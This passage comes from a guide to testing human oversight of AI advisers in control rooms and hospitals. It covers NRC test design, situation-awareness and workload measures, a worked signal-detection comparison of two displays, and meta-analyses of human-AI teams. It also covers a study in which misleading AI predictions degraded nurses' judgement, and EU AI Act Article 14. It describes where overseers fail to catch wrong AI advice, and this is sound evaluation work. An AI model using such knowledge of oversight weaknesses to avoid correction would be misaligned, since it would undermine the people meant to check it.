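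The NRC warns against filling a test with scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook, or are widely expected to go well. It also asks that tests include failed sensors and screens, heavy workload, sudden changes from quiet to busy periods and, as far as possible, fatigue.

### Participants, comparison and training

The people in the test should resemble those who will do the work. For a nuclear plant, these are licensed operators, not engineers or instructors who happen to be available. The NRC also rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their good record.

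A fair test compares at least three conditions: people using the new display with the AI, people using a good conventional display with the same AI, and people working without the AI. The team can score the AI alone from its recorded advice. If the team wants to know whether the new graphics help, both displays should contain the same information.

When a study has only a few crews, each crew should use every display and face a similar range of scenarios, in an order that varies between crews. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because that evens out differences only when there are many crews.

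Training should continue until performance stops improving from one trial to the next, and it should not include the test scenarios. Much research on people and AI falls well short of this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 task trials, and no feedback on which answers were right. People in such a study have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

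Practice for a control room test should include some wrong AI recommendations, and participants should learn afterwards which ones were wrong. During the measured trials, they should get only the feedback they would get at work. A short pilot with other people will show whether the scenarios and questions make sense.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
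| Detection | Record whether and when the person reports or acts on a problem | Whether the person knows what the problem is |
| Diagnosis | Ask for the cause and compare it with the true one | Whether the person would have looked for a cause without the question |
| Time | Measure from the first visible sign to detection, decision and correct action | Whether a quick answer was careful or lucky |
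| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation and ask about the plant and the AI | What happens between the freezes |
| Workload | Ask for ratings after each scenario | Peaks during the scenario that people forget or average out |
| Eye tracking | Record where people look and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Stated trust | Use a questionnaire | What people do when advice arrives |
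| Actual reliance | Count right and wrong advice separately, accepted and rejected | Why people accepted or rejected it |

The best-known measure of situation awareness is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The tester stops the simulation without warning, hides the screens and asks the operator questions. For DURESS, these might be "Is reservoir 1 filling or emptying?", "Why?" and "When will it reach its limit?", one for each level of situation awareness. The tester checks the answers against the simulator's data. If there is an AI adviser, the tester should also ask what its advice assumes, for example whether it assumes that pump A is working.

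Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, point out that freezing the task interrupts the work and may change what people pay attention to. Hiding the screens also turns the questions partly into a memory test, and an operator who can read a value at a glance has less reason to memorise it. In another method, SPAM, people answer the questions while the task continues, which adds to their workload. In a third method, people rate their own awareness, but someone who has missed a fault has no reason to give a low rating.

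The usual workload questionnaire is NASA-TLX, which covers several kinds of demand and strain, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Its results can matter even when people perform equally well with two displays. As Xiao and colleagues explain, people can stay accurate for a while by working harder, so on a busy day their performance may drop first with the display that demands more effort.

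Eye tracking is most useful for explaining errors. Suppose an operator mistakenly accepts the advice to drain reservoir 1. If the operator never looked at the flows in stream A, the display may need to make them more prominent. If the operator looked at them and still accepted the advice, the problem is more likely the training or the form of the display.

Hattab argues that evaluators should judge a system by how well the person and the AI perform together, not by trust scores. Trust ratings can still help when compared with people's actual decisions, for example to identify people who say they distrust the AI but accept everything it recommends. Those decisions also need careful interpretation, since people may press "accept" for reasons other than trust, such as gaining control of an aircraft.

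Before the test, the team should decide which measures determine whether the display passes and which only help explain the result. The NRC accepts a pass mark based on an engineering requirement, an existing system, a range of earlier systems or expert judgement. For an AI adviser, it makes sense to base the pass decision on what happens to the plant and how people respond to dangerous advice. When two measures of the same thing disagree, the team should find out why before relying on either.

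### A worked comparison of two displays

Suppose a team tests displays A and B with the same 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Assume for now that rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome, and rejecting a right one always produces a wrong outcome. Suppose also that accepting a wrong recommendation is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

| | Display A | Display B | Accept everything |
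|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right advice rejected | 9 of 180 | 27 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Correct outcomes | 180 − 9 + 12 = 183 | 180 − 27 + 16 = 169 | 180 |
| Cost | 8 × 20 + 9 = 169 | 4 × 20 + 27 = 107 | 20 × 20 = 400 |

A produces the most correct outcomes, and B produces fewer than having no human at all. But B is the best choice when errors are weighted by how serious they are, and accepting everything is by far the worst. B stays ahead of A as long as a missed error is more than 4.5 times as serious as a wrong rejection. The team should settle this ratio with the people who would bear the consequences before seeing the results.

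The lower cost does not mean that B helps people judge advice. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong from how ready they are to reject advice of any kind. It measures the first with

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.05), or 1.90. For B, it is z(0.80) − z(0.15), or 1.88. People are about equally good at telling right from wrong with either display, but B makes them more suspicious. The team might get the same benefit by keeping A and training people to reject more often when a missed error would be serious.

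The numbers are also small. The difference between catching 12 and 16 errors out of 20 could easily be chance, but the difference between 9 and 27 wrong rejections is much harder to explain that way. The evidence for B's drawback is therefore stronger than the evidence for its advantage. To have a good chance of confirming a rise from 60% to 80%, the team would need roughly 80 wrong recommendations with each display, and probably more if the same few people judge them all.

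The AI may also make fewer errors in real work than in the test, where the team included extra ones on purpose. The average cost per recommendation is

e × (1 − c) × k + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that people catch, k the cost of a missed error, and r the share of right recommendations that people reject. In the test, e was 10%. If it is 1% at work and people behave as they did in the test, 1,000 recommendations would cost about 130 with A, 189 with B and 200 with no human check. A is now the better display. B is worth its extra rejections only if the AI is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. People may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so even these figures could be too favourable to both displays.

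Finally, an operator who rejects bad advice may do something just as bad, and one who rejects good advice may find another solution that works. The simulation should therefore continue after each decision so that the team can score what happened to the plant.

### Comparing the pair with each partner alone

Many studies compare how well a person and an AI do together (joint performance) only with how well a person does alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* why this test is too easy. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by following it every time, which raises the question of why the person is needed.

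*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied a great deal between experiments and depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

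Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. This fits the argument for showing operators the work domain, but the meta-analysis did not test that argument.

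Human-AI pairs lost accuracy when they had to choose between set options and tended to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain itself was not statistically significant. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did the parts it was better at.

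These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern holds, AI will now outperform people more often, and adding a person will more often lower average accuracy. Average accuracy may be the wrong standard for a safety-critical system. A designer who used it would reject display B in the example above, even though people using B avoid most of the serious errors.

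Newer results are mixed. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* reports on 46,912 emergency visits in 2024. Nurses correctly predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient in 81.6% of cases, and a model did so in 85.4%. Combining the two predictions was no more accurate than using the model alone.

Berger and colleagues are more optimistic. They reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that human-AI pairs tended to do better when people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice and people got this feedback, pairs scored 0.30 standard deviations above the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, none compared the same task with and without it, and the uncertainty range around the 0.30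 estimate includes zero. The finding is a good reason to test the effect of feedback, which many operators rarely get at work.

An average can also hide what happens when the AI fails. Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a study of this in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes on relevant data, or with both. They were scored on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

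Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, including on cases that nurses handled easily without the AI. A fall of 100% means, roughly, that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that participants were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

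Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes highlighted data that did not support the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) mentions that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent bar might have drawn less attention away from the other evidence, though the study did not test one.

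Most participants were students rating old cases, and experienced nurses at a bedside might do better. But the study shows why the team should report results separately for good, mediocre and bad advice. Suppose an AI improves performance by 60% in nine cases and worsens it by 110% in the tenth. The average gain of 43% would hide the failure in the tenth case, which could be an emergency.

Morey and colleagues also warn against fixing only the failures that a test reveals, because no test finds them all. If operators accept the advice to drain reservoir 1, the team can fix the AI's handling of that sensor, but it should also find out why they accepted the advice despite the conflicting flows. The team then needs to test the redesigned display with scenarios that participants have not seen.

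### What reviewers ask for

In a nuclear review, the company has to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the NRC will accept the design. It also has to consider whether several minor problems add up to a serious one, and generally has to check each correction with the method that found the problem. NUREG-0711, which guides the reviewers, is not law. Much of it can be tested, for example by checking whether a crew keeps the simulated plant within its limits. A pass applies only to the events sampled, and the company must also document the test's limits, such as the absence of pressure to keep the plant producing.

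Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text as amended in July 2026, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The law sets no pass marks, so the tests below are suggestions.

| Overseers must be able to | Possible test | What remains uncertain |
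|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Ask where the AI is weak, then measure detection of faults | Anomalies outside the sample |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Compare decisions with wrong advice and with no advice | Whether awareness changes what people do |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what a recommendation means and what will follow from it | Unusual outputs |
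| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Give dangerous advice and record the response | Whether people would dare to do so under pressure from managers |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Measure the time from the decision to a safe state | Failures that also affect the stop control |

The second requirement is the hardest to test. Overseers could describe automation bias correctly in a questionnaire and still accept a wrong recommendation, so the team should measure how they respond to wrong recommendations. Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 and similar frameworks for requiring human oversight without examining how AI affects overseers' judgement.

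Oversight is also meant to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among these requirements. A test of oversight should therefore include errors that an AI can still make after passing its accuracy tests.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amendment postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

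EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, publishes guidance on explainability, which is how well people can understand how an AI reached its result. The amendment also changed the EU's aviation safety regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so a team building an air traffic tool should check the current requirements with EASA. The team can test whether controllers find an explanation in time, understand it and use it to reject faulty advice. To check whether the explanation is also faithful, the team has to test the AI itself, for example by changing the inputs the explanation mentions and seeing whether the recommendation changes.
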